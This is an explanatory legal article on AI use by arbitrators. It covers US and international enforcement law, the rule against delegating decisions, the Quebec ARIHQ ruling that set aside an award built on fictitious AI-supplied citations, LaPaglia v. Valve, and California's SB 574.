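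The one remaining opening is for the parties to name the company that operates the tool as arbitrator. Evans responds that a company can arbitrate only through the people who act for it. He is probably right, but the FAA has no equivalent of the French rule that limits legal entities to organising the arbitration, so a US court would have to reach that conclusion by interpreting the Act.

Evans's conclusion about AI acting alone is probably correct, but it has less support than he claims. No US court appears to have decided the question.

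If he is right, the builder could still try to enforce the ruling, but only by suing the owner for breaking a promise to accept it. That would be an ordinary lawsuit, without the FAA's streamlined confirmation, and the owner could raise the usual contract defences.

States would also gain more say. In a 2024 article that Evans summarises, David Horton agrees that the FAA covers only decisions by a person, and concludes that each state may decide whether to allow robot arbitration. This matters most to consumers and employees. The FAA generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements for unfavourable treatment. If rulings by AI alone fall outside the Act, a state could ban them in standard contracts with less risk of federal law overriding the ban. California has already restricted arbitrators' use of AI in SB 574.

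### When a human signs an AI draft

Evans's objection to AI acting alone largely disappears when a human arbitrator issues the award, because a named person then holds the appointment, can be biased or corrupt in the ordinary sense, and answers for the result. Evans therefore thinks the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator is probably acceptable.

But he thinks a signature is enough only if the human who signs has exercised independent judgment. That requires access to the underlying evidence, the expertise to assess the AI's analysis and the power to reject it. An arbitrator is not really arbitrating if they only look for obvious errors, have too little time to evaluate the draft or are under institutional pressure to accept it.

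Evans applied this test to the AAA's published design in December 2025, before the tool had produced an award. The design gives the arbitrator the record and full power to revise, but it cannot show whether arbitrators use that power. His conclusion therefore applies to the system as described, and it would not protect an award that an arbitrator had approved without reading it.

Using AI in a way that passes his test may save little time or money, as Richman and Sabbath point out, because the arbitrator still analyses all the evidence independently. The legally safest use of the tool therefore also saves the least.

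### Enforcing the award in another country

If the owner's money is abroad, the builder needs the New York Convention to enforce the award. The law firm Akin identifies two possible objections to an award that an AI tool drafted and a human issued. The owner could argue that it was not "made by arbitrators" under Article I(2), or that enforcing it would offend public policy under Article V(2)(b). Article V(1)(d), which covers irregularities in the tribunal's composition or procedure, may matter more than either.

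Article I(2) says that the term "arbitral awards" "shall include" awards by arbitrators appointed for each case and awards by "permanent arbitral bodies to which the parties have submitted". Akin treats this as a requirement that arbitrators make the award, but the text only extends the term to standing institutions and does not define an arbitrator. A company selling AI rulings might even claim to be a permanent arbitral body, although the drafters in 1958 can only have meant institutions staffed by people. Article I(2) is therefore a serious obstacle for a ruling by AI alone. A human signature should usually remove it, since an arbitrator whom the parties accepted has then issued the award. Akin is more cautious and thinks the human's role may reduce the risk without eliminating it.

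Under Article V(1)(d), a court may refuse enforcement if the composition of the tribunal or the procedure "was not in accordance with the agreement of the parties". The court looks to the law of the place of arbitration only if the parties made no agreement on the point. So if the builder and the owner agreed to a ruling by AI alone, the owner could not complain under this provision that no human took part. But the courts at the place of arbitration could still set the ruling aside under their own law, for example because that law requires the arbitrator to be a natural person, and Article V(1)(e) would then let courts elsewhere refuse to enforce it.

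Article V(1)(d) works the other way when a human signs an AI draft. Parties who use the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) tool agree that a human will review its preliminary decision. If the arbitrator signs without reading, the owner has not received the agreed procedure. The signature does not correct that failure, but it makes it harder to prove, because a court will normally presume that arbitrators did their job.

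Public policy varies from country to country. US courts read the exception narrowly. A federal appeals court held in *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974) that it applies only where enforcement would violate the country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". A documented review by a human arbitrator should satisfy that standard. A signature on an unread draft might not, particularly if nobody told the parties about the AI. Omer Er, another practitioner in Er and colleagues, argues that a public policy challenge becomes plausible if nobody discloses how far the AI was involved and what data it used.

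France exempts international cases from article 1450, which makes it harder to argue that French public policy always requires a human arbitrator. But the exemption predates AI arbitrators by years, and its drafters were probably thinking of companies that act through people. Akin advises parties to work out, before agreeing to use the tool, where they might have to enforce the award and how the laws of those countries treat AI.

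### The rule that the arbitrator must decide in person

The rule that arbitrators cannot delegate their decisions is much older than AI. It exists because parties choose an arbitrator for that person's judgment. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 provides that "the authority of an arbitrator is personal and ceases on his death".

Arbitrators may still have help. In large cases they often appoint a tribunal secretary, usually a younger lawyer, who organises the documents and may summarise arguments or draft parts of the award. Some secretaries have done so much that the losing party accused them of deciding the case. These disputes are the closest precedent for AI drafting.

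In *P v Q* (2017), the chair of a London tribunal accidentally sent a paralegal at one party's law firm an email meant for the tribunal's secretary, asking for the secretary's reaction to that party's latest submission. The party asked the English High Court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing among other things that they had left too much of their work to the chair and the secretary. The London Court of International Arbitration had already removed the chair because of remarks he had made at a conference, not because of the email.

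Mr Justice Popplewell refused to remove the remaining arbitrators. He held that each arbitrator has a "non-delegable and personal decision-making function" and must exercise independent judgment, but that asking for a secretary's opinion did not in itself show a failure to do so. He added that the best practice was to avoid involving a secretary in anything that might amount to expressing a view on the merits.

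In the *Yukos* arbitration, a tribunal seated in The Hague ordered Russia in 2014 to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the Yukos oil company. In the litigation that followed, Russia argued that the tribunal's assistant, Martin Valasek, had written much of the awards. He had billed more hours than any of the three arbitrators, and a linguist hired by Russia concluded from the writing style that he had written most of the key sections.

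The Hague District Court annulled the awards in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding this point. The Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020 and rejected the argument about the assistant, reasoning that even if he had drafted substantial parts, the arbitrators had adopted the text and taken responsibility for it. The Dutch Supreme Court let that part of the ruling stand in 2021. So the courts of a country that allows only natural persons to be arbitrators were willing to accept someone else writing a large share of the text.

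In *Sacheri v Robotto* (1989), the arbitrators were not lawyers and had a legal expert resolve the legal issues. Italy's Court of Cassation held that arbitrators could not hand over their decision in that way. The distinction between drafting an award and deciding the case is hard to apply when the arbitrator has accepted a complete draft.

### How far an AI tool resembles a secretary

The secretary cases establish that an award is not invalid merely because it contains words someone else wrote. If the arbitrator in the building dispute reads the emails, checks the draft against them and decides that the owner complained too late, it shouldn't matter whether a junior lawyer or an AI tool wrote the first version.

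The comparison with secretaries is less convincing when the tool recommends a result. Popplewell advised arbitrators not to involve secretaries in the merits, but the American Arbitration Association (AAA) built its tool to analyse the merits. An arbitrator who privately asks a chatbot who should win is in a much weaker position than one using the AAA's tool, because parties in an ordinary arbitration haven't agreed to that kind of analysis and the AAA tool's users have.

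Secretaries are also accountable in ways that software is not. The parties normally know who the secretary is, can object to the appointment and can expect the secretary to disclose conflicts and keep information confidential. If a secretary's chronology omits the owner's first complaint, the arbitrator can ask why. A chatbot will answer the same question fluently, but its answer is newly generated text and may not reflect how it produced the chronology.

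A tool trained on past awards can also repeat the same mistake in every case it handles, whereas a secretary's blind spot affects only the few tribunals that employ them. Er warns that such a tool could entrench old biases and suppress new legal arguments that were missing from its training data.

The evidence would also be different with an AI tool. Russia could point to Valasek's billed hours and compare his writing style with the arbitrators'. An AI tool bills no hours, and its prose may look much the same whether the arbitrator used it to polish a decision already made or to make the decision. A software log of the arbitrator's work could be better evidence than billed hours or writing style, but a losing party would need access to it.

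The English and Dutch courts were willing to trust arbitrators who took responsibility for work that others had helped with. Those cases involved experienced arbitrators and trained lawyers, and neither court had to consider an assistant that can invent a legal authority. Litigants have started to ask whether that trust should extend to awards written with AI, as in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*.

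## When have courts set aside an award because of AI?

At least one court has set aside an award because of AI. On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan in Montreal set aside an award after finding that every legal authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fictitious. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes it as the first publicly reported case of its kind. The best-known American challenge, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, ended without a ruling on AI.

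### A claim nearly three years late

The Montreal dispute described in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) was about payment for unoccupied beds. Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults, signed contracts with a public health authority in August 2019 but did not receive its first resident until July 2022. It sought about C$1,225,000 for the period in between, when it said several of its beds were available. The authority, now part of Santé Québec, refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November.

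A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, gave a home 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024. The agreement also required the parties to choose from a list of ten arbitrators, and they appointed Michel Jeanniot. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

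ARIHQ and Osman had argued that the 90-day deadline was unlawful because article 2884 of Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the legal time limit for suing, which in this case was three years. Jeanniot answered that the deadline was a "forfeiture" clause, under which a party that misses a deadline loses its right, rather than a time limit of that kind. He said such clauses are valid if they are clear and freely negotiated, and he cited five sources for this.

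| Source in the award | What Jeanniot cited it for | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand | Forfeiture rests on freedom of contract | Nobody could find the article |
| Court of Appeal, 2005, Montreal and a union | Clear and reasonable forfeiture clauses are enforceable | No such decision; the reference number belongs to another case |
| Superior Court, 2011, *Groleau* | Contractual forfeiture is lawful | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
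| Court of Appeal, 2002, *Tremblay* | A forfeiture clause in a collective agreement is valid | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
| Arbitration award, 2018, CHU Ste-Justine | An arbitration panel accepted a 30-day limit in a contract | No such award; a similar reference number leads to a case about a 30-day limit in the Labour Code |

Jeanniot relied on no other legal sources for his own reasoning. The award's other case references appear in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

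### Why the judge set the award aside

Like the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), Quebec law gives courts a closed list of grounds, set out in article 646 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Article 645 forbids courts to re-examine the merits. ARIHQ and Osman relied on two of the grounds, arguing that the award was contrary to public policy and that the arbitrator had not followed the applicable arbitration procedure.

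Justice Sheehan rejected the first argument. An arbitrator's mistake of law does not make an award contrary to public policy, even if the mistake concerns a rule of public policy. He also doubted that the result was wrong. In 2012 the Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract, reasoning that a contractor has no right to sue until it gives notice. Jeanniot could have cited that real precedent for enforcing the 90-day deadline. But the judge disagreed with Jeanniot's use of the term "forfeiture", because in Quebec only legislation can create one. The invented sources therefore supported a legal theory that Quebec law does not accept, although it may well allow the result.

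The second argument succeeded. The judge agreed with Santé Québec that the use of AI is not on the list in article 646, but he held that this did not settle the matter, because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. If the arbitrator hands the decision to someone or something else, the parties have not received the procedure they agreed to.

He gave several reasons for the ban on delegation, including the duty in article 644 to keep deliberations secret and public confidence in arbitration. The most interesting reason drew on the Court of Appeal's observation in an earlier case that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it on paper. An arbitrator who gets the justification from a machine skips the step at which he might have changed his mind. Arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants and help with translation,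 as long as they remain responsible for the text.

A Quebec court can cancel an award for a breach of procedure only if the breach is significant, so a formal slip that could not have affected the outcome does not count. The court then considers how serious the breach was in that arbitration, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and the judge thought a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

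Santé Québec also objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. The judge replied that the ordinary civil standard of proof (more likely than not) applied, and that looking up the reference numbers had proved the decisions did not exist. Because all the sources were fictitious, he considered it "inevitable" to conclude that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

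He cancelled the award with costs and ordered the parties to select a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman did not win any money. The new arbitrator can still find that the notice came too late.

The judge wrote that not every award that contains erroneous references or was drafted with AI should be set aside, and that the outcome could differ if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* likewise concludes that AI drafting would not in itself have justified setting aside the award if the arbitrator had verified the authorities.

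### What the arbitrator says he did

According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told the trade publication *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities. He admitted that he did not check them because he trusted the service.

If that is accurate, "delegated" is a strong word, because a human decided the case and the AI tool supplied the footnotes. The judge did not mention this explanation in the judgment and inferred the delegation from the award itself.

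The award might have been set aside anyway. A search for real cases on forfeiture could have led Jeanniot to the rule that only legislation can create one, and he would have had to rethink his reasoning, if not his result. *AI in Arbitration*, an article by the law firm Adams and Reese, suggests that an award may be less open to challenge, even if it contains errors, when the arbitrator reaches findings first and then uses AI only for drafting or organisation. Jeanniot's account puts him close to that position, but his award was still set aside. Courts will also have trouble applying the distinction, since often only the arbitrator knows whether the decision came before the draft.

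### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia buys computer games on Steam, the online store run by Valve. In October 2023 he began an arbitration against Valve with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), claiming that Valve's breaches of competition law had made him pay about $3,267 too much. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his case together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024, and the hearing produced a 2,000-page transcript. The last brief arrived on 23 December. Fifteen days later, on 7 January 2025, Saydah issued a 29-page award rejecting all the claims.

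LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate the award. His lawyer's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) gave three reasons, the last of which concerned AI. The other two were that Saydah had combined the claims without consent and had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share.

The evidence of AI use was circumstantial. According to Morrow, Saydah told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and said he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The award also contained uncited statements about the games industry that, she argued, had no basis in the record. They concerned horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China.

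A law clerk in LaPaglia's legal team then asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. The response listed awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation as signs of AI. This is very weak evidence, because ChatGPT has no record of who wrote a pasted paragraph and can only go by its style. A person writing in a hurry can produce the same faults.

Valve attacked the ChatGPT answer hardest, calling it the only purported evidence, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*. That understates what LaPaglia had. The uncited facts were a better sign that something had gone wrong, because an arbitrator is supposed to decide on the record, but they don't show that the source was AI. Valve's answer, as Reynolds summarises it in *US Court Considered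 whether to Vacate an Award*, was that humans also make factual mistakes and write oddly, and that neither is a ground for vacating an award.

Valve also pointed out that the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned by an arbitrator for filing a letter with citations fabricated by AI. It added that the petition to vacate quoted a passage from an 1853 Virginia case that the case does not contain. The Volokh Conspiracy traced that passage, which looked like another hallucination, to what appears to be an old printed annotation to the case. The words were real but misattributed, so a citation that fails a check is not always an AI's invention.

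On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) without considering any of this. The FAA does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over a petition to vacate, so LaPaglia needed another basis. The underlying dispute involved competition law, which is federal, but since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters* a court must look only at the petition and not at the dispute underneath it. The other possible basis was a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000. The award was for zero dollars, and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800 in damages in the arbitration. He argued that his legal fees would bring the total above $75,000, but the judge held that he had not shown this and that she could not count the fees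 anyway.

The award appears to stand. Valve told the judge that a state court in Washington had confirmed it on 30 June 2025.

The Chateau Marmont decision of May 2026 would not have helped LaPaglia. It preserves a federal court's power over a case that the court has already paused for arbitration, but he had gone straight to the AAA. Consumer claims are often as small as his, so state courts will probably hear many of the American challenges over AI, including those where the consumer has a much stronger argument than he did.

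### Would other courts follow Quebec?

None of the FAA's grounds for setting aside an award expressly mentions the agreed procedure. The closest is that the arbitrators "exceeded their powers". Morrow cited a 1992 Ninth Circuit decision, *Western Employers v. Jefferies*, that reads this ground in a similar way to the Quebec judge. The appeals court ordered an award vacated because a party had not received the arbitration it had contracted for. Steam's contract promised "a neutral arbitrator", a written decision and a statement of reasons, so a customer could argue that reasons written by a chatbot don't meet those terms.

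She also cited *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which the same court vacated an award because an impostor had sat on the panel, although nobody could tell whether he had influenced the other arbitrators. If a judge treated an AI tool like the impostor, the challenger would not have to prove that the tool changed the result. But everyone in *Move* knew that the impostor had sat on the panel, whereas LaPaglia could not prove that Saydah had used AI at all.

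David Horton's doubt that one invented citation "would be enough" makes sense, because a single false case is hard to distinguish from an ordinary legal error. Justice Sheehan might have agreed with him. An American party with facts like ARIHQ's, where nothing in the legal analysis was real, would have a better argument, but it would still have to persuade the judge that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI and not merely made a mistake.

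Courts outside the United States may find the Quebec ruling easier to use. Wolters Kluwer notes that the ground in article 646 closely mirrors grounds in Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention and in the UNCITRAL Model Law. Most courts applying those texts also require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the result.

In England, according to Mayer Brown, an arbitrator who introduces invented authorities without letting the parties comment may have breached the duty of fairness. A party challenging the award must also show substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently. A party that fails to notice an opponent's invented case during the arbitration may lose the right to complain about it later, because checking a citation takes minutes. This rule cannot apply when the false case first appears in the award.

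Mayer Brown suggests that a French court could annul an international award if AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator, but the firm relies partly on article 1450, which does not apply to international cases.

### Proving reliance that leaves no trace

Justice Sheehan could infer delegation because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. If all five sources had been real, the award would almost certainly have survived, however Jeanniot had produced it. After the ruling, Simson (2026) asked "how would you even be able to tell?" about awards without such glaring errors, in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

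Suppose the arbitrator in the building dispute uploads the file to a chatbot and asks who should win. The chatbot drafts an award that finds the owner complained too late and cites three cases. The arbitrator confirms that the cases exist, changes a few sentences and signs. A reader could not tell the award from one written by an arbitrator who had spent a week studying the exhibits. The owner can see that it ignores the email in which they complained in time, but overlooking an email is an ordinary mistake of fact, and courts do not set awards aside for that.

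So under the reasoning in *ARIHQ*, courts are more likely to set aside an award for careless use of AI than for dependence on it. Jeanniot says he made his own decision, and the award was set aside because of his footnotes. If an arbitrator let AI decide the case but checked the footnotes, the award would stand under the same reasoning. Jeffrey Hamera, a partner at the law firm Duane Morris, told Simson that Jeanniot's use of AI was "a little behind the curve" and called the case "kind of an anomaly". If he is right, and arbitrators increasingly check their citations or use tools that draw on real legal databases, citation errors will become a rarer sign of AI use, even if arbitrators rely on AI just as much.

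An invented case in an award doesn't always prove that the arbitrator used AI, because the arbitrator may have copied it from a party's brief. That was unlikely in *ARIHQ*, because the false sources appeared in the arbitrator's own analysis and not in his summary of the parties' arguments.

The arbitrator's prompts, search history and successive drafts would be better evidence. Adams and Reese expect courts, institutions and legislatures to face demands for clearer rules on access to such material. Justice Sheehan treated the secrecy of deliberations as a reason why arbitrators must not consult outsiders, but an arbitrator could also invoke it to refuse to hand over a chat log.

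Several sets of AAA rules allow a party to have an arbitrator disqualified, for example for failing to perform the job diligently, but only before the award. A party that was never told about the AI will usually start to suspect its use only on reading the award, when it is too late to seek disqualification. Under the AAA's standards on AI, arbitrators should review the evidence directly and verify AI outputs, but, as Adams and Reese point out, the standards do not make clear how a party would prove a breach or what the remedy would be.

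Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. Such a record can protect a decision from being set aside. Santé Québec had cited Canadian cases in which the Federal Court rejected complaints that software had made the decision. The software was Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that immigration officers use to view applications. Justice Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer had decided. Similar evidence would help an arbitrator wrongly accused of letting AI decide. Such records are less useful to a losing party with a justified suspicion, because the arbitrator chooses what to record.

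### Later challenges, and judges who use AI

Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026), a review published in September, still named only two court challenges, *ARIHQ* and *LaPaglia*. Yet experts interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) had said around the middle of the year that AI was leading to more challenges to awards. Both may be right, since some challenges may still be pending and AI may be a minor complaint in others, as it was in LaPaglia's petition.

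Bloomberg Government reports that several judges have also faced a backlash over AI-related errors in their rulings. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which Justice Sheehan quoted, forbid judges to delegate their decisions to a computer program. He also quoted an Ontario judge, who wrote in 2025 that a decision based on fake laws would be "an egregious miscarriage of justice".

A party that loses in court because of an invented case, however, can appeal, and the appeal court can examine the law for itself. Justice Sheehan noted, without deciding the point, that a court with this power might uphold a decision despite a procedural breach if it found no error. A court reviewing an arbitration award lacks this power, so it cannot save an award that rests on invented cases by finding that the result was correct. It can only leave the award in place or cancel it, and in Quebec the parties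 had to begin again with a new arbitrator, who may reach the same answer.

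## What does California's 2026 law forbid arbitrators to do with AI?

California's legislature has set rules in advance for how arbitrators use AI, whereas Justice Sheehan had to decide after the fact whether Michel Jeanniot had relied on it too much. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 (SB 574) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first US state statute aimed specifically at the use of generative AI by lawyers and arbitrators. The statute's rules for arbitrators are only a few lines long, and the main one has no defined limit.

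### Two prohibitions

The bill adds section 1282.1 to the California Arbitration Act, part of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from "outside the record" without first making "appropriate disclosures" to the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. The section preserves arbitrators' existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence.

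Under California's disclosure rule, Jeanniot would probably have had to tell the parties which authorities his AI tool had supplied before he relied on them. Either side could then have found out within minutes that those authorities did not exist, and nobody would have needed to prove that he had delegated anything. The mediator and former judge Puri (2026), in *AI in ADR*, also thought the rule seemed to target legal research.

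The rule is vaguer about other uses. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the statute does not specify what an "appropriate" disclosure contains or when letting the parties comment would be impractical. It is also unclear whether an AI analysis of the parties' own exhibits is "outside the record". If the arbitrator in the building dispute asks a chatbot to assess the owner's emails, the emails are in the record but the chatbot's assessment is not. The rule more naturally reads as covering only new facts and authorities, which would let the arbitrator keep this use of the chatbot secret. The AAA's disclosure guidance is stricter because it covers any AI use that materially affects the arbitrator's reasoning.

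SB 574 also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output. They must disclose their use of AI in documents submitted to a court, but Mayer Brown points out that the statute leaves open whether this duty extends to documents submitted to an arbitrator.

### What legislators took out

SB 574 started in February 2025 as a technical change to a law on University of California contracting, and then became a housing bill. Its author, Senator Umberg, replaced the contents with rules on AI on 5 January 2026. That version contained several duties for arbitrators that the Assembly removed on 13 August.

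| Rule for arbitrators | January 2026 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Do not delegate any part of the decision-making process to generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose AI-generated information from outside the record before relying on it | Yes | Yes |
| Do not let AI replace independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence | Yes | No |
| Avoid delegating tasks to AI if this could influence procedural or substantive decisions | Yes | No |
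| Do not assume that sources exist if the AI tool cannot cite them verifiably | Yes | No |
| Take responsibility for all aspects of the award | Yes | No |
| Existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence continue | No | Yes |

The deletions may have mostly removed repetition. In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) that the draft used "various synonyms for 'delegate'", which generally appeared to fall under one basic principle.

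The draft's rule about tasks, which was deleted before enactment, would have restricted arbitrators further than the enacted law does. A chronology can easily influence a decision without being one, so the draft would have required arbitrators to avoid AI summaries in almost any case that turned on the facts. Courts often infer from such a deletion that the legislature did not want the rule, so using AI summaries carries less legal risk under the enacted law than it would have under the draft.

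The deleted clause on responsibility also implied that arbitrators could lawfully use AI to help them decide, because it applied regardless of any use of AI tools "to assist with the decisionmaking process". The enacted rules for lawyers still distinguish between delegating the practice of law to AI and using AI to assist in it, but the rules for arbitrators no longer include similar wording. The amendment therefore removed some of the best evidence that an arbitrator may use AI to help with the decision itself.

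Dropping the clause on independent analysis probably matters most for the quality of human review. An arbitrator who read the AI's draft but none of the exhibits would plainly have violated that clause. Under the enacted law, the losing party would have to argue that the arbitrator delegated part of the decision or breached the general duty of diligence.

The Senate's staff analysis still listed the ban on delegating influential tasks when the Senate approved the final text on 31 August, more than two weeks after the Assembly had removed the ban. The Assembly's analysis was correct on this point. If lawyers cite the Senate analysis as evidence of what senators intended, a court should give it little weight, because the ban is not in the statute.

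### Who supported and opposed the bill

The Senate passed the bill by 39 to 0 in January. On 31 August, the Assembly passed it by 75 to 0 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 39 to 0. Umberg, quoted by Mayer Brown, wanted decisions entrusted to arbitrators to be "made by people, not algorithms".

The bill's registered supporters were Oakland Privacy, the campaign group TechEquity Action and the California council of the Service Employees International Union. Oakland Privacy was mainly concerned about lawyers entering personal information into public chatbots, and called the bill's standards modest.

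The American Arbitration Association (AAA) registered its position in July as "Oppose Unless Amended". It argued that safeguards should be carefully calibrated so that they did not impede responsible use of new technology. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee reported that the AAA wanted clearer rules on AI and protection from liability when an arbitrator uses it. The AAA had a product at stake, but its request for clarity was reasonable.

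The AAA also objected to a separate part of the bill that covered complaints under the State Bar's certification programme, because it weakened the confidentiality of mediation. Legislators narrowed that part to mediations in which at least one party has no lawyer. They did not define delegation or add any protection from liability. In late August the AAA was still listed as an opponent, along with the California Dispute Resolution Council and three other groups of lawyers and dispute resolution professionals.

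### Applying the law to the ladder

Section 1282.1 is easiest to apply at the top and bottom of the ladder of AI involvement.

| Rung | Likely position | In the building dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Allowed | Putting the exhibits in date order decides nothing |
| Summarising | Probably allowed | The arbitrator can use the chronology but should still read the emails |
| Legal research | Allowed, but the arbitrator probably has to disclose authorities that the parties did not cite | Both sides can comment on the cases about late completion |
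| Analysis of issues | Disputed | The AI concludes that the owner complained too late, and the arbitrator considers that conclusion |
| Drafting the award | Probably allowed after the arbitrator has decided; disputed before then | The AI writes up the arbitrator's finding, or proposes one |
| Deciding | Forbidden | The AI's order binds both sides without any human decision |

The words "any part" make the middle cases hard to classify, because deciding a case involves finding facts, identifying the issues, weighing arguments and writing reasons. The respondent to White & Case's survey who considered summarising part of the "cognitive process of decision-making" would presumably count AI summaries as forbidden. AI drafting might be forbidden too, since judges sometimes change their minds while writing their reasons, as Justice Sheehan noted.

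If every mental step counts, though, the law forbids almost every use of AI that saves an arbitrator any thought. That is hard to reconcile with the disclosure rule, which assumes that arbitrators will sometimes rely on AI output. Legislators must therefore have intended to distinguish assistance from delegation, but they did not define the difference.

### Is a draft award a delegated "part" of the decision?

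The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator is the clearest example of this problem, because it analyses the issues and drafts the award before the human arbitrator becomes involved.

On a strict reading, the law forbids using an AI tool to draft a decision, even if a human reviews the draft carefully. The ban covers any part of the decision-making process, not just the final decision. Under the AAA's own rules, the AI tool makes a "preliminary decision", and it is hard to argue that this falls outside the process. Human review may improve the result, but the AI has still made the preliminary decision. The law also has no exception for parties who agree to use the tool.

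Puri concluded in April that the bill would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California. The law firm Reed Smith also thought arbitrations based in the state could not use it. Both were writing about the earlier draft, which included the rules on independent analysis and influential tasks. The ban on delegating "any part" of the process has not changed since, so their main argument still applies.

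On a more lenient reading, delegating means giving up authority, and an arbitrator who can reject the whole draft has not given up any. In *P v Q*, Mr Justice Popplewell took a similar view of arbitrators who ask a secretary's opinion. The Assembly's analyses support this reading, because they describe the aim as stopping arbitration providers from using AI to make "the actual judgment in the case". The law firm Farella Braun + Martel expects the parallel ban on delegating the practice of law to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026). It would be odd if "delegate" had a much broader meaning for arbitrators than for lawyers in the same bill.

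A more technical defence is that the arbitrator has delegated nothing, because the parties agree to have the AI make a preliminary decision when they sign up, before anyone appoints the arbitrator. This fits the words "an arbitrator shall not delegate", but it would let an institution arrange a delegation that an individual arbitrator may not make. Legislators probably did not want that, since their staff cited the AAA's tool as one of the reasons for the bill.

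The strict reading fits the statute's words better, but the lenient one fits its stated purpose. WilmerHale does not choose between them. It concludes that the law may require more human decision-making than the AAA's rules do, but does not specify whether meaningful human review can cure earlier AI involvement.

The AAA's refusal to take binding cases in California is consistent with the strict reading but does not confirm it, because a provider has good reason to avoid becoming the test case. An arbitrator who studies the file, reaches a conclusion and only then asks an AI tool to write it up should be much safer, at least if the arbitrator also checks the reasons. The AAA's published workflow does not require arbitrators to work in that order.

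### What the law leaves out

Section 1282.1 provides no penalty, such as a fine or disciplinary process, for an arbitrator who delegates a decision, whereas a lawyer who files an unverified citation in court risks sanctions. Reed Smith made the same observation about the earlier draft, noting that courts and the State Bar would enforce the bill against attorneys. SB 574 creates a complaints procedure for the State Bar's certification programme, but the programme is voluntary and had not begun operating as of August 2026.

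The section also does not state what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rules. The losing party would probably turn to an older provision, section 1286.2 of the same code, which allows a court to vacate an award if the arbitrator's conduct broke the California Arbitration Act and substantially prejudiced a party. The new section is part of that Act, which gives challengers an argument that LaPaglia did not have. Mayer Brown expects that awards showing signs of improper delegation may face challenges under the statute.

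But the challenger must still prove the delegation, and SB 574 does not require arbitrators to keep a record of how they used AI or to show one to the parties. The disclosure rule may not apply either if the arbitrator's chatbot worked only from the exhibits. From January, an arbitrator who signed an unread AI draft with accurate citations would be breaking California law, but would probably face no consequences.

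The law covers only generative AI, which it defines as systems that can produce "derived synthetic content" such as text, images, video or audio. Suppose a program compares the builder's claim with thousands of past awards and returns only a 78% chance of success, or a figure for damages. The arbitrator could adopt the number without thinking and arguably not break section 1282.1, although the general duty of diligence would still apply. This gap may matter in practice, because calculating damages was the use of AI that respondents to White & Case's survey were most willing to accept.

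The definition is broad in other ways. Assembly Appropriations Committee staff noted that it depends on what a system can do, not how people use it, so it probably covers the AI features built into legal research platforms.

The section does not state whether it applies to arbitrations already under way on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown treats it as a rule for arbitrations seated in California, so companies that want an AI-drafted award may be able to choose a seat elsewhere. The section also may not cover international commercial arbitrations within the state, because section 1297.17 of the code replaces sections 1280 to 1284.2 in those cases, and the new section falls within that range.

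### Could federal law override it?

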